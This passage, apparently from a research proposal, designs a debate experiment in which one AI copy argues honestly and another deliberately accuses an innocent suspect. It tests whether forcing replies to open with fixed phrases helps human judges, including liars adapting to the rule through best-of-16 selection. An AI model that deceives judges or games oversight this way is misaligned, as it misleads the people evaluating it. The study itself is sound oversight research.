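1. Two copies of an AI model read a story. The honest debater accuses the culprit, and the other accuses an innocent suspect. Each makes an opening argument.
2. Each debater then raises three objections to the other's argument.
3. In half the debates, the debaters reply however they like, in up to 50 words. In the other half, they have the same 50 words but must begin with "I accept", "That is not so", "That does not follow" or "The question is unclear".
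4. A program enters an objection as accepted if the reply doesn't begin with one of these. Debaters can't withdraw an acceptance later. If a debater calls a question unclear, the opponent may rephrase it once, and the debater must then choose one of the other three answers.
5. People who haven't read the story each judge one debate.

Both debaters need a chance to adapt to the rule, because otherwise the test will only measure how well it works against liars who haven't tried to get round it. For each turn, a debater could write 16 versions and submit the one that an AI practice judge rates most convincing. The researchers should repeat this selection separately with and without the rule. They should also run every story both with the honest side speaking first and with it speaking second. This would separate the effect of speaking first from the difficulty of the story, which Liu and colleagues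 couldn't fully do.

The experiment would compare the honest side's advantage, meaning its win rate minus the dishonest side's, with and without the rule. If honest debaters win 60% of the free debates and 70% of those with fixed answers, the rule has raised their advantage from 20 percentage points to 40. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 356 verdicts in each half, or 712 people in total, nearly twice as many as Liu and colleagues had in their analysis. It would need more if many people judged the same few stories, since their verdicts wouldn't be fully independent.

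The researchers should also count how often each side accepts a false objection. An honest debater who needs three sentences to explain a subtle point may do worse when forced to start with "That does not follow". If the rule puts honest debaters at a disadvantage about as often as liars, the debates may become easier to follow without becoming more reliable.

If the advantage rises, the next step would be to train debaters under each set of rules and repeat the measurement as training continues. Choosing the best of 16 replies is mild pressure compared with training, and DeepMind's critic conceded often at first but rarely later. The rule would be worth keeping only if the honest side's extra advantage lasted after dishonest debaters had time to adapt to the rule.
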